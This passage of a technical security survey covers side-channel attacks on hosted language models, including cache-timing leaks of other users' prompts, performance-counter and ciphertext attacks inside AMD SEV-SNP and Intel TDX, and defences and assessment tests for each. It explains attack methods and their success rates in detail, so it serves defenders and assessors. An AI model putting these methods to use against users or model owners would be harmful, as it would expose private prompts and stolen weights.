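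In practice, most alarms could be false. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 documents, of which another user has recently uploaded 10. An attack that detects 89% of those 10 finds about 9 but also raises about 50 false alarms. The attacker can't simply repeat the test, because the first attempt puts the document into the prefix cache.

A semantic cache leaks through a much larger time difference, because returning the stored answer to a similar prompt takes milliseconds instead of seconds. In a test with the open-source program GPTCache, the attacker tried to find out whether a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. The attack detected 81.4% of such prompts with one query and 95.4% with five. With five queries, it also falsely detected a match in 15.2% of cases in which the user had named the same person with a different illness. The attacker has to know roughly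 what kind of request to expect, but not its exact wording.

In August 2024, the same researchers found that 7 of 11 commercial services replied faster to repeated prompts, a sign of prefix caching. This doesn't prove that different customers shared a cache. The services have also changed since then, so assessors need current results for the service they are checking. By December 2024, for example, the time difference the researchers had seen with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was no longer stable.

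### Separating users and what it costs

Giving each user a separate prefix cache stops these attacks, because other people's prompts no longer speed up the attacker's. However, separate caches for each account would not have protected the victim in the DeepSeek test, because the victim and the attacker used the same application, which sent all requests through its developer's account. Such an application has to label each request with the person who sent it, or the service has to turn off prefix caching for that application.

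The cost depends on how much text different users have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured reuse in three collections of prompts:

| Collection | Reuse within one user's prompts | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Conversations with several turns | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompts for many tasks | 0% | 63.1% |

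A service for long conversations keeps most of the benefit of caching when each user has a separate cache, because each new turn repeats the user's own earlier text. A service that puts the same long instructions before every request loses much more of that benefit. In Chu and colleagues' tests, separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for Llama 2 70B.

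Selective sharing is meant to recover some of this loss. Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, treats all new text as private and checks it in the background. It uses simple rules to find items such as phone numbers, a small language model to find less obvious personal information, and a larger one to decide doubtful cases. Text that passes becomes available to other users, but SafeKV makes it private again if the pattern of reuse looks like an attack. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV reduced the overhead in time to the first token by up to 40.58% and increased throughput by up to 2.66 times.

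This protection depends on classifying text correctly. A draft contract may be confidential even if it contains no phone number or other personal information, so an operator would have to add rules for such text. Marking more text as private makes the system safer but slower, and *Mirage* (2026) points out that users of that text then have to wait for it to be fully recomputed. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) also separates selected prefixes instead of whole caches.

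A simpler compromise is to share only the system prompt and keep everything else separate. This works if the system prompt is public, but a secret one would still be open to the token-by-token attack.

Other defences keep the sharing but make the attack harder, though not impossible. The server can require a match of several tokens before it reuses anything, so the attacker must guess them all together. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, raising the minimum from one token to four reduced the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49% and increased the queries per token from 215 to 471.

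The server can also delay fast replies until they look like slow ones. Chu and colleagues argue that this gives up most of the benefit, because the delay has to match even unusually slow replies. If the delays are small and random instead, an attacker can average them out. *Isonomy* (2026) describes a method that calculates when to release each reply and works across a group of servers. It also lists attacks that observe the order of replies instead of their timing. Some servers give priority to prompts that match stored text, so a delay that hides the time saved may still reveal the order.

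An assessor can use two accounts to test whether their prefix caches are separate. The first account sends a long random text. The second then sends the same text and, in a separate request, a new text of equal length. If the repeated text consistently gets a faster reply, the accounts share a prefix cache. The test needs many repetitions with fresh text each time, because a large service may send the original and repeated texts to different servers. The assessor should also run the test between two users of the same application.

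### Answers whose speed depends on the text

Separate caches don't hide how long the model takes to write an answer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses this time to estimate the number of tokens in the answer. Adiletta and Sunar explain that this number can reveal the language of a translation or the category that a model has assigned to a text. The attacker has to time the victim's replies, for example by watching encrypted network traffic, and know how answer lengths differ between the possible languages or categories. Operators can't switch this leak off as they can a prefix cache, because every model of this type takes longer to produce more tokens.

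Speculative decoding adds a more detailed signal, because several tokens appear in one step whenever the small model predicts them correctly. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that this pattern identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with accuracy from 91.6% to nearly 100% depending on the method of speculation. The attacker must be able to see how many tokens arrive in each step and must have recorded the patterns of the candidate prompts beforehand. When the attacker had only similar prompts to practise on, such as questions about common diseases, accuracy fell to between 20% and 40%, compared with 2% to 6% for guessing. According to *Speedbumps* (2026), Carlini and Nasr also showed that speculative decoding and similar techniques leak information about users' queries through timing differences that a remote observer can measure. Sending tokens at a fixed rate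 would hide the pattern, but users would lose some of the speed.

*GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits the power-saving feature of Intel's AMX matrix unit. The processor switches the unit off when it has been idle, and the next matrix instruction has to wait for it to restart. The delay depends on how long ago the program last used the unit and can reach 20,000 clock cycles, or about 7 microseconds at 3 GHz. The researchers used these delays to infer which experts a mixture-of-experts model had selected, a choice that depends on the text. They found more than a dozen places in common machine-learning software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, where the delay could reveal information. An attacker has to time the model's work to within microseconds and know which timing belongs to which expert. Such precise timing is far easier from a program on the same server than across a network. The leak doesn't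 apply to a model that runs entirely on a GPU, although the researchers expect other accelerators with similar power-saving features to have the same weakness.

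## What performance counters add

A performance counter gives only a total for the interval between two readings. A malicious host can shrink that interval to one instruction by single-stepping a confidential virtual machine and reading the counters after every step. This matters mainly for a model inside a TEE, where the host can't read the memory directly.

### Who can read the counters

Each core has a few counter registers, and the operating system or hypervisor chooses which events they count. Linux denies ordinary users access to them by default, so a co-located attacker can't use them unless an administrator has relaxed that setting. Whoever controls the host has full access, but some trusted execution environments (TEEs) stop or hide the counters while protected code runs.

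| Where the model runs | Can the host read its counters? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary process or virtual machine | Yes |
| Intel SGX enclave in production mode | No, most counters stop while the enclave runs |
| Intel TDX virtual machine | No, the counters are switched on entry and exit |
| AMD SEV, SEV-ES or SEV-SNP virtual machine, without counter virtualization | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine on Zen 5 or later, with counter virtualization | No |

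Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD's processor design. AMD confirms in its 2024 security bulletin *Performance Counter Side Channel* that none of the three versions of SEV protects the counters by itself.

In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) measured how much an AMD host can see through performance counters. They ran a set of benchmark programs on a Zen 3 server processor, first directly and then inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, and monitored 335 types of event from outside. The direct run triggered 226 types and the protected run 228, with 219 in common. For 111 of the shared types, the two totals were within about 20% of each other. Encrypting the virtual machine's memory therefore hid almost none of this activity from the host.

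A host can observe 228 events, but not all of them will depend on a secret. The processor can count at most six at a time, so an attacker has to choose which to count. The attacks by Gast and colleagues use five events.

### From totals to single branches

In the CounterSEVeillance attack, the host tracks page faults to detect when the virtual machine reaches the page that holds the code of interest. It then single-steps through that page and reads the performance counters after every step. When the code calls a function on another page, the host lets that function run at full speed. Afterwards, the attacker matches the recorded steps against a copy of the same program.

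The differences between successive readings show what each instruction did. This example uses invented starting values:

| Counter | Before the step | After, if the branch was not taken | After, if the branch was taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed instructions | 5,000 | 5,001 | 5,001 |
| Completed branches | 800 | 801 | 801 |
| Taken branches | 430 | 430 | 431 |

An instruction that isn't a branch raises only the first counter. An unconditional jump raises all three, as a taken branch does, but the attacker can tell the two apart using their copy of the program.

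Single-stepping failed in about 0.02% of attempts, letting more than one instruction run before the interrupt, and 19.3% of traces with 1,000 uninterrupted instructions contained at least one such error. The counters help fill these gaps. Suppose three instructions ran at once, including a function call, which always counts as a taken branch, and one branch with an unknown outcome. The program took the unknown branch if the taken-branch counter rose by two, but not if it rose by one.

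Counters can also reveal the approximate size of a division's result. On Zen 3, a division takes one extra clock cycle for every nine bits in its result. In the code that Gast and colleagues studied, the counter for division cycles rose by 7 when the result was below 512 and by 8 when it was larger. Earlier researchers had failed to detect this difference on Zen 3 by ordinary timing, because a single cycle is too small to distinguish from noise. Using the counter, Gast and colleagues correctly classified every division result in a routine as large or small in 398 of 400 runs.

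### What the attacks recovered

The main target was an RSA signature, which proves that a message comes from the holder of a private key. The encryption library Mbed TLS takes or skips a branch depending on each bit of that key. Gast and colleagues recovered all ten 4,096-bit keys they tried without error, each from a single signature. Recording a signature took about 200,000 steps and just over seven minutes. They set the library to process one key bit at a time and rely on earlier work to claim that the attack extends to other settings.

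Another attack targeted a program that checks six-digit login codes. The program compares the digits one by one and stops at the first wrong one, so the number of branches shows how many digits are correct. The attacker can therefore guess each digit separately. Finding the code took 31.1 guesses on average, compared with about 500,000 without the leak. The attack took an average of 18 seconds, less than the 30 seconds for which each code was valid.

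The same program stores the secret it uses to calculate the codes as a string of characters. It decodes each character by searching a list of 32 from the beginning until it finds a match, so the number of branches reveals the character's position in the list. The attack recovered the complete secret in 74 of 86 attempts, each in less than a second. The division leak affects HQC, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Gast and colleagues showed that the counters provide the information that published key-recovery methods need.

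These victims are cryptographic and password programs, so the success rates are weak evidence about inference software. The same coding habits may still be present there. For example, a tokenizer that compares text with vocabulary entries may stop at the first mismatch, and a search through a list of special tokens may stop at the first match. An assessor can look for such code, but Gast and colleagues didn't test any.

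Performance counters add the most information when a secret changes which instructions run within a page. They add less to the attack on the embedding table, where page-fault tracking alone can often identify the token.

### A direct test on neural networks

Counters can also reveal a network's architecture without single-stepping. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, using 30 widely used networks from PyTorch's official library. They ran each network 1,000 times in a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV while the host recorded four counters covering completed operations, dispatched operations and processor cache activity.

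In a related test on websites, the host read the counters every millisecond for three seconds. The researchers collected the neural network traces in a similar way, then trained a recurrent neural network, a type that processes sequences, to turn the readings into a list of layers. It got 90.5% of the layers right on the victim's virtual machine.

That accuracy probably overstates the risk to an undisclosed design. The training and test runs appear to come from the same 30 networks, so the classifier may have learned to recognise whole networks instead of identifying each layer. The researchers give no baseline, although many networks repeat the same few types of layer in a predictable order. The attack recovers the sequence of layers, but the researchers report no results for layer sizes, weights or users' data.

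Blocking a few events would probably not prevent the attack. Lou and colleagues calculated how much information each event gives about the secret and found that more events were revealing for neural networks than for website visits or keystrokes. They attribute this to the networks' heavy use of memory and arithmetic.

It is an open question whether the method works on language models, but sampling seems fast enough. A model with 32 layers that produces ten tokens per second on a CPU spends about 3 milliseconds on each layer per token. A host that reads the counters every millisecond would get about three readings per layer, which may be enough to count the layers.

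### What this could mean for activation functions

None of these experiments tried to recover weights, so what follows is an inference from how the attacks work. When Spielman and colleagues attacked SGX enclaves, they had to count single steps to tell apart the different ways the exponential function can return. On SEV-SNP without counter virtualization, the host could read the instruction count from a performance counter.

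An attacker who can read a counter of executed instructions would only have to know when the program enters and leaves the page that holds the function. Page faults reveal both moments, and the difference between the two counter readings gives the number of instructions in between. Two page faults per call would replace an interrupt after every instruction. This could save a lot of time, since adding single-stepping made the test program of Zhang and colleagues take about 15 times as long.

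The taken-branch counter could also distinguish two paths with the same number of instructions. If a compiler has turned ReLU into a branch, for example, reading this counter while single-stepping would show whether each neuron's sum was positive. In a language model, the pattern of active neurons depends on the text, so this leak could expose information about prompts as well as weights.

Code that uses vector instructions avoids much of this danger. Recovering weights requires control over numeric input, which counters don't give an attacker.

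An assessor who counts instructions to test the activation functions can extend that test on SEV-SNP by reading the branch counters and the division-cycle counter from the host.

### Code or data?

AMD originally argued that the counters could be left visible because they reveal which program is running, not the data it processes. AMD calls identifying a program this way fingerprinting, and does not include it among the attacks SEV-SNP protects against because a customer's code is usually not secret.

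Gast and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the code can work out data from the branches it takes. The RSA result confirms this, since a private key is data. The attacker needs a copy of the program to interpret the trace, so if code is usually public, as AMD argues, the attack becomes easier. Much inference software is open source, so a host can easily get a copy.

AMD and Gast and colleagues still disagree about who should fix the problem. AMD advises developers to avoid memory accesses and branches that depend on secrets. Gast and colleagues object that a confidential virtual machine contains an entire operating system and many ordinary programs, and that auditing them all could take decades of work. AMD's advice is practical for the parts of a model server that obviously handle tokens, such as the tokenizer, but much harder to follow for the web server, the logging software and everything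 else that touches a user's text.

A secret architecture is less protected than a secret key. Recognising a network from its counter readings is a form of fingerprinting, which AMD's stated protection doesn't cover, however accurate the attack is.

### Counter virtualization on Zen 5

In the 2024 bulletin, AMD announced a hardware remedy, counter virtualization, for processors from Zen 5 onwards. The processor saves a virtual machine's counter values in a protected area when the machine stops and restores them when it resumes, so the host can no longer use the counters to see what the guest has done. Gast and colleagues found that the feature was missing on their Zen 3 and Zen 4 machines, though they thought AMD might add it through an update.

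*Hardware-Assisted PMU Virtualization* (Shukla and Das, 2026), a presentation from AMD, lists the feature as available from Zen 5 and shows the host's attempts to read a confidential guest's counters as blocked. It also reports that the patches for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, were still a request for comments, an early stage of review. A provider could therefore have Zen 5 servers and not yet use the protection.

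Linux already includes a software version, in which the hypervisor saves and restores the counters itself. This keeps the host's measurements separate from the guest's, but it can't protect against a malicious hypervisor, which can skip the step. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the hardware feature is active on the virtual machine being assessed, because the processor's model number isn't enough to show this.

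Hiding the counters hampers honest providers, who use them to balance load and to detect customers who mine cryptocurrency or attack other tenants. It also does not stop the host's other attacks, because the host can still observe page faults and the processor cache.

### Adding noise to the counters

A customer who can't change the hardware can try to hide the model's activity from inside the virtual machine. Lou and colleagues built a defence called Aegis that does this by running random amounts of extra instructions. It sets those amounts using differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting how much any observation reveals about a secret. Aegis reduced the accuracy of their attacks from over 90% to as little as 2%. At the settings they recommend, it made neural networks 4% to 5% slower and raised processor use by about 8% to 9%.

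Adding noise to the counters with extra instructions has two weaknesses as protection for a model. First, a host could average out the noise over many requests, because the model's architecture is the same in each one. Lou and colleagues argue that a host can't make the virtual machine repeat the same secret many times, but that may be true only of secrets such as a visit to a website. They suggest adding a fixed amount of noise for each secret, which averaging wouldn't remove, but they report no test of this. Second, Gast and colleagues point out that a host that single-steps the virtual machine can identify the extra instructions and ignore their effect on the counters.

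*TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes blurring the counters in the processor. The host would still get approximate totals, which are enough for managing a server, but could no longer observe individual instructions.

In this design, the processor updates the host's counters only after the virtual machine has completed a set number of instructions, by default one million. It also adds a random error of up to 1,024, positive or negative, to the reported total. If a new total would be lower than the last one reported, the processor repeats the last one.

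With this error, a single event changes the chance that the reported total goes up, but by no more than about 0.3 percentage points. An attacker needs roughly 160,000 measurements to detect such a small change reliably. Doubling the range of the error would quadruple that number.

| Attack | Without TEEcorrelate | With TEEcorrelate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 18.14 seconds | 34.7 days |
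| Secret behind the login codes | 0.58 seconds | 285.4 days |
| RSA key | 7.15 minutes | 824.6 days |
| HQC encryption | 6.13 minutes | 27.0 days |

These figures come from the conference poster by Weissteiner and colleagues. The abstract of their paper gives a range of 1 to 775.6 days for the same set of attacks, so the exact times are uncertain, but the increase is very large in both versions. The times are for an attacker who knows everything about the virtual machine except the secret and whose single-stepping never fails, so a real attack would take longer.

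An attack that takes a day is far too slow to threaten a login code that expires in 30 seconds. Model weights may stay in use for years, though, and a provider may run the same model on many servers. An attack that takes 825 days would take just over eight days if it could be divided evenly among 100 machines.

TEEcorrelate would probably do little against the attack on architectures, because it deliberately preserves broad trends. To hide a website visit, Lou and colleagues added about 33 million events to one counter over 3,000 readings. That is about 11,000 per reading, more than ten times the largest error TEEcorrelate allows by default. A busy core can complete more than a million instructions in a millisecond, so the delayed updates wouldn't hide much at that timescale either.

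Customers also can't turn on TEEcorrelate themselves, because it requires changes to the processor or its built-in control software, called microcode. Weissteiner and colleagues calculated an overhead of at most about 0.09% for a hypothetical version on SEV-SNP.

### Cache and memory-bandwidth monitoring

AMD's server processors have a separate set of monitoring features, meant to stop one customer's program from slowing another's. They report how much of the last-level cache a virtual machine occupies and how much data it moves between that cache and main memory. Related controls let the host limit both. In *A Systematic Look at Quality-of-Service Feature Effects on Side Channels*, Neela, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) used these features to spy on SEV-SNP virtual machines on Zen 4 processors.

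Bandwidth monitoring is more precise than cache monitoring. It counts every 64-byte cache line that moves between the last-level cache and memory, while cache monitoring reports occupancy in steps of 16 KiB. Neither shows which addresses the program used. The host can read both measurements from another core while the virtual machine runs normally, so a defence that looks for the constant interruptions of single-stepping wouldn't detect the monitoring.

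The host can strengthen the signal by giving the virtual machine less cache, which forces more of its data to come from memory. It can also reduce noise by changing a firmware setting. Under one setting, the processor periodically cleared part of its cache records, which added 88 KiB of traffic every 60 milliseconds. Neela and colleagues no longer saw this extra traffic after switching to another setting.

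Researchers used bandwidth monitoring in an attack on RSA encryption and also tried to detect keystrokes and identify websites. They scored those two tests by F1, a measure from 0% to 100% that falls with both missed and false detections. Restricting the virtual machine's resources raised the keystroke score from 89.1% to 96% and the website score from 44.7% to 72.1%.

AMD considers these attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Its bulletin AMD-SB-3035, *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), repeats the advice to avoid secret-dependent memory accesses and offers no hardware fix. Counter virtualization may not hide the quality-of-service features, because the host reads them through different registers from the ordinary performance counters.

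For a language model that runs on the CPU, bandwidth monitoring could reveal the model's size and the number of decode steps in an answer, though this is again an inference. If the model has 8 billion two-byte parameters, the CPU has to read about 16 GB of weights, or 250 million cache lines, from memory for every step. Each step should therefore appear as a burst of traffic about the size of the weights. When the server answers several users at once, each step produces a token for every user, so the number of bursts no longer gives the length of any one answer.

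## What encrypted memory hides and what it leaves visible

Memory encryption stops a malicious host from reading a model's weights or its users' text, but the host can still see which pages or cache lines a program uses, when and how often it uses them, and how long the work takes.

### One weight's path from disk to core

One weight of a language model running in a confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP might be a two-byte number in a 16 GB model file.

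The TEE doesn't protect model weights stored on disk. AMD (2020) explains in its SEV-SNP white paper that the technology protects only data in use, and recommends full-disk encryption, in which software inside the virtual machine encrypts everything it stores. Without disk encryption the host can copy the weights file, and even with it the host sees which disk blocks the virtual machine requests, and when. A 16 GB read at start-up reveals the model's approximate size. If the server loads a customer's adapter from disk only when that customer sends a request, the disk requests reveal which adapter is in use.

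The disk can't write to the virtual machine's private memory, so the weight arrives in a shared page that the host can read, where only the disk encryption protects it. Software in the virtual machine then decrypts the weight and writes it to a private page.

Before the weight reaches main memory, it passes through the memory controller, the part of the processor chip that reads and writes main memory. The controller encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Eight two-byte weights share a block, 32 share a cache line and 2,048 share a page. The host can't decrypt the block, because the key stays in hardware registers that software can't read directly. But the host knows where the page is because it assigned the memory, and on many machines it can also read the encrypted bytes.

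When the model needs the weight, the memory controller decrypts it, and the processor cache and the core hold it unencrypted. The host can't read it there either. If the host interrupts the virtual machine while the weight is in use, the processor encrypts the registers before the host takes over. But the host can learn from a page fault that the program used the page containing the weight, and from the processor cache roughly which cache line it used.

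When the core writes a result back to memory, the host can see whether the encrypted block at that address changes. This is the first thing the host has seen that depends on the weight's value.

### What the encryption achieves

Memory encryption greatly improves security by stopping the host from copying the weights out of memory. Without it, a cloud provider can read them directly, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi note in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), and copying 16 GB takes seconds. With it, an attacker has to infer the weights piece by piece through side channels. Spielman and colleagues used 24,000 runs to recover 1,200 parameters this way.

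The gain depends on the owner giving the disk key only to a genuine TEE. To check this, the owner asks for an attestation report, in which the processor signs a description of the virtual machine and its firmware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), Shen and Qin show that a malicious host can forge these reports on EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Their software-only attack extracts the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys. With a forged report, the host could trick the owner into sending the disk key to an unprotected machine, then decrypt the whole model file. An owner of valuable weights should therefore not rely on a Milan server's report alone.

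Newer processors can have flaws too. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware error on some Zen 5 products that could let a host administrator compromise the integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD has released or scheduled fixes, so the assessor should check the firmware version as well as the processor model.

### What the host sees on each platform

The table shows what a malicious host can observe through software alone. It covers only private memory, because the host can read any page that the protected program shares with it.

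| Signal | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Address | Page visible, as numbered by the program | Page visible, as numbered by the virtual machine | Page visible, as numbered by the virtual machine |
| Page fault | Visible | Visible | Visible, through commands to Intel's trusted software |
| Processor cache state | Visible | Visible | Visible |
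| Duration | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Disk request | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Ciphertext change | Hidden | Visible, unless Ciphertext Hiding is active | Hidden |

Unlike SEV-SNP, TDX doesn't let the host change a protected page's permissions directly. The host has to send a trusted component a command to block the page, but it can misuse this command to cause the same faults. Intel could restrict such commands in a later update.

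The platforms differ most in the last row. *Obelix* (2025) explains that the first version of SGX protected only a small amount of memory and could encrypt the same data differently each time. Newer versions protect far more memory and no longer vary the encryption in this way, but they still block unauthorised reads of the encrypted data. TDX also blocks such reads, while SEV-SNP originally allowed them.

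### How encrypted data can reveal a repeated value

A ciphertext side channel lets a host infer changes in data by watching whether its encrypted form changes or repeats. It exists because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. In simplified form, the processor computes

ciphertext = E(value ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption with the virtual machine's key, T is a number derived from the physical address, and ⊕ is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. A different address gives a different T, so the host can't normally compare values at two addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time.

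Suppose a program writes four numbers in turn to the same block. The ciphertexts here are invented and shortened:

| Write | Value | What the host reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9C41 |
| 2 | 7 | 52E8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9C41 |
| 4 | 0 | 9C41 |

The host sees that the first value returned at the third write and stayed at the fourth. If it learns that 9C41 stands for zero at this address, it can recognise every later zero there. Building a list of such matches is called a dictionary attack. A collision attack uses only whether two writes were equal, so the host doesn't need to know any values.

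Constant-time code, cryptographers' usual defence against side channels, doesn't help here. Such code performs the same instructions and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. *CipherGuard* (2025) describes a routine that swaps two numbers if a secret bit is 1. A constant-time version writes to both memory locations whether or not it swaps the numbers, so page faults and the processor cache don't reveal the bit. But if the two numbers differ, their ciphertexts change only when the bit is 1.

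Mixing a fresh number into every write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store that number to decrypt the data later. With an 8-byte number for each 64-byte cache line, a 16 GB model would need another 2 GB of protected memory. Each access would also take longer.

### From encryption keys to neural networks

The first attack of this kind, *CIPHERLEAKS* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), targeted the encryption library OpenSSL rather than a neural network. It worked against the library's constant-time versions of two signature schemes, RSA and ECDSA. When a virtual machine pauses, the processor saves its encrypted registers at a fixed place in memory. The attacker could recover private keys by comparing the ciphertexts from many pauses.

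AMD responded by mixing a random value into the registers before each save, but this protects only the saved registers. In *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, Li, Wilke and colleagues show that the same leak can occur in any memory page, including those that hold a program's working data.

A neural network's working data is exposed this way. The weights don't change after loading, but the network repeatedly writes intermediate results to the same addresses. ReLU makes repeated values more likely because many of its outputs are zero.

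In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan, Liu and colleagues used these repeats to build working copies of networks. They trained a neural network to produce weights for a substitute model from a trace of ciphertext changes. The attacker needs to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the victim model classifies its input or predicts a number. The copies' weights differ from the victim's, but the copies were 77% to 97% accurate. The method splits classification into yes/no questions, on which guessing is right half the time if both answers are equally common.

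A companion attack, *CIPHERSTEAL* by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, recovers the images and videos that users submit. The researchers tested 13 networks in more than 100 settings, and the success rate was above 90% in half of them.

Neither attack is complete. *HyperTheft* relies on other tools to collect its traces. Yan, Huang and colleagues object in *Relocate-Vote* (2025) that both attacks assume some way to separate the network's writes from everything else in memory, such as a tool that monitors the program's instructions. A host can't run such a tool inside a protected virtual machine. The attacks were tested on networks that classify inputs or predict numbers, so the accuracy figures don't apply to a language model that writes text.

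### Relocate-Vote: a language model among the victims

Yan, Huang and colleagues found a way to compare data from different addresses. AMD's security processor has a memory-management command that lets the host move a protected page. Moving many pages to the same physical location one after another encrypts them all with the same values of T. The most common ciphertext in each block almost always stands for zero, because memory contains so many zeros.

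The researchers sampled 4,096 pages in about 8 seconds on a third-generation AMD EPYC processor. After that, the host could move any page to the same location and see which of its 256 blocks contained only zeros. Unlike the earlier attacks, this one also works on data that the program wrote long ago and no longer changes.

They tried it on three victims:

- In ordinary server programs, they found the location of a common code library, which operating systems randomise to make break-ins harder.
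- From software for three-dimensional data, they recovered the shape of a patient's head from a CT scan.
- With ReLULlama2-13b, a version of Llama 2 that uses ReLU, they estimated the geographical location of places named in prompts.

In the third test, every prompt asked for the coordinates of a place. For each token, a layer of this model produces 13,824 ReLU outputs of four bytes each. Four outputs share an encrypted block, so the host can observe only whether all four are zero, which leaves 3,456 yes/no values per layer.

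The researchers trained a simple statistical model on these values from 31,668 prompts and tested it on another 7,917. For a layer about 60% of the way through the network, its predictions had an R² of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An earlier study had reached 0.896 with access to the complete internal state of an ordinary model. Most predictions were accurate enough to identify the continent.

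The researchers simulated this part of the attack. They ran the model, read its ReLU outputs directly and grouped them as an attacker would see them, rather than extracting them from the encrypted memory of a running virtual machine. Extraction seems feasible, since they measured a time of about 2 milliseconds per page, and one layer's outputs for one token fill about 14 pages, which would take about 28 milliseconds to check.

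The attack inferred the subject of a prompt from the model's encrypted working data, but it did not recover the prompt's wording or any weights. It also depends on the exact zeros that ReLU produces, and the standard Llama 2 uses a smoother function that rarely produces them.

### Heracles: testing guesses

*Heracles* (2025), by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes a related attack that does more than recognise common values. The attacker places data of their choice inside the virtual machine, for example by sending it network traffic, then moves the page containing this guess to the victim page's former location. If the ciphertexts match, the guess was right. A random 16-byte block would take about 2¹²⁷ guesses, too many to try, so the attack targets data that changes one byte at a time. With at most 256 possibilities per byte, the researchers recovered passwords, encryption keys and website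 login cookies, but they did not attack a neural network.

Some memory copies can be forced to proceed byte by byte, which might expose weights while a program copies them, but nobody has tested this. Even if each byte needed only one page move, at 2 milliseconds per move, 16 GB would take about a year and a small 20 MB adapter would take about 11 hours.

The comparison is much easier if the host already has a likely copy of the data. For example, the host could check whether a virtual machine contains a particular public model by comparing a few blocks of weights.

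### Ciphertext Hiding on Zen 5

AMD's remedy, Ciphertext Hiding, stops the host from reading the encrypted memory of a protected virtual machine, so software on the host can't carry out any of the ciphertext attacks above. The feature doesn't hide page faults, processor cache use, disk requests or how long the work takes. Performance counters need a separate protection, counter virtualization.

According to Yan, Huang and colleagues, the feature requires an optional mode of the memory chips as well as a Zen 5 processor. The virtual machine's owner also has to request the feature in the launch policy. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't turn it on with their Zen 5 processors because the hardware, firmware or BIOS didn't support it. When Yan, Huang and colleagues checked Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds for their 2025 paper, none offered it, and the clouds' SEV-SNP machines used older processors.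 This may have changed, so an assessor should check the machine's attestation report for the feature.

For older processors, AMD published a firmware specification in May 2025 that allows restrictions on the host's ability to move pages. These restrictions limit *Relocate-Vote* and *Heracles* but make memory harder to manage. The host can still watch a value change at a fixed address, so the original leak remains. Software such as *Cipherfix* (2022) can reduce that leak by preventing repeated ciphertexts, but Schlüter and colleagues say existing software defences don't stop *Heracles*.

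Someone with physical access can get around Ciphertext Hiding by reading the data as it moves between the processor and the memory chips. *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that extracted secrets from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, even with Ciphertext Hiding. The "hidden" entries in the table's last row therefore apply only to software attacks. AMD's white paper puts attacks on the memory connection of a running machine outside its threat model.

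### Who is responsible for the remaining leaks

AMD has excluded most of these side channels from the attacks that SEV-SNP is designed to prevent since it introduced the technology. Its 2020 white paper lists observation of the processor cache, page tables and performance counters among the threats it considers, but says that the hardware doesn't specifically prevent such attacks. AMD advises developers of sensitive code, such as encryption libraries, to write it to resist them. According to the paper, the host may read encrypted memory because AMD considered the encryption sufficient to keep the data confidential, but *CIPHERLEAKS* disproved that the following year.

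AMD has kept to this position. In its February 2026 bulletin on Zhang and colleagues' SNPeek toolkit, it names Ciphertext Hiding and counter virtualization on Zen 5 as remedies for two of the leaks. For the rest, it recommends constant-time algorithms and avoiding secret-dependent accesses "where appropriate". AMD gave the same advice in May 2026 in response to Hornetz and colleagues' TDXRay, although TDXRay examined Intel's TDX.

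Intel also leaves page-table and processor cache observations outside TDX's threat model. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes constant-time encryption code and data-independent memory accesses as a remedy for both companies' products.

Researchers reply that this advice doesn't suit a whole virtual machine. Gast and colleagues object to hardening an entire operating system and all its programs, and their objection applies to every signal in the table. Customers would also have to rewrite their software, although they chose a confidential virtual machine so that they could run it unchanged. Spielman and colleagues add that machine-learning libraries aren't checked for side channels as encryption libraries normally are, and they call for similar checks.

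The advice to write constant-time code also fails against ciphertext side channels, because such code is especially exposed to them. Matrix multiplication already avoids secret-dependent memory accesses, but *HyperTheft* still exploits its results. Changing a program to store fewer zeros would weaken *Relocate-Vote*, but Yan, Huang and colleagues warn that this is difficult and could harm speed and compatibility. Using hardware to block the host from reading the ciphertext is a much more practical solution to this leak.

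Even where developers can follow AMD's advice, a model's operator has to apply it or find a supplier who has. When a vendor calls a leak out of scope, the operator can't count on a later security update to fix it.

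## Language models inside encrypted virtual machines: two attacks measured

In 2026, two research groups tested whether a malicious host can learn users' text from a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. Both recovered most of the text without decrypting any memory. Hornetz and colleagues used their TDXRay toolkit to follow the tokenizer as it looked up pieces of the prompt. In *SparSEEty*, researchers at Yonsei University observed which weights the model read for each token.

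TDX is in some ways a harder target than AMD's SEV-SNP. It hides encrypted memory and performance counters from the host and includes a defence against single-stepping. Other researchers have bypassed that defence, but each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds. Hornetz and colleagues did not use single-stepping because the delay is easy to detect and Intel plans a fix.

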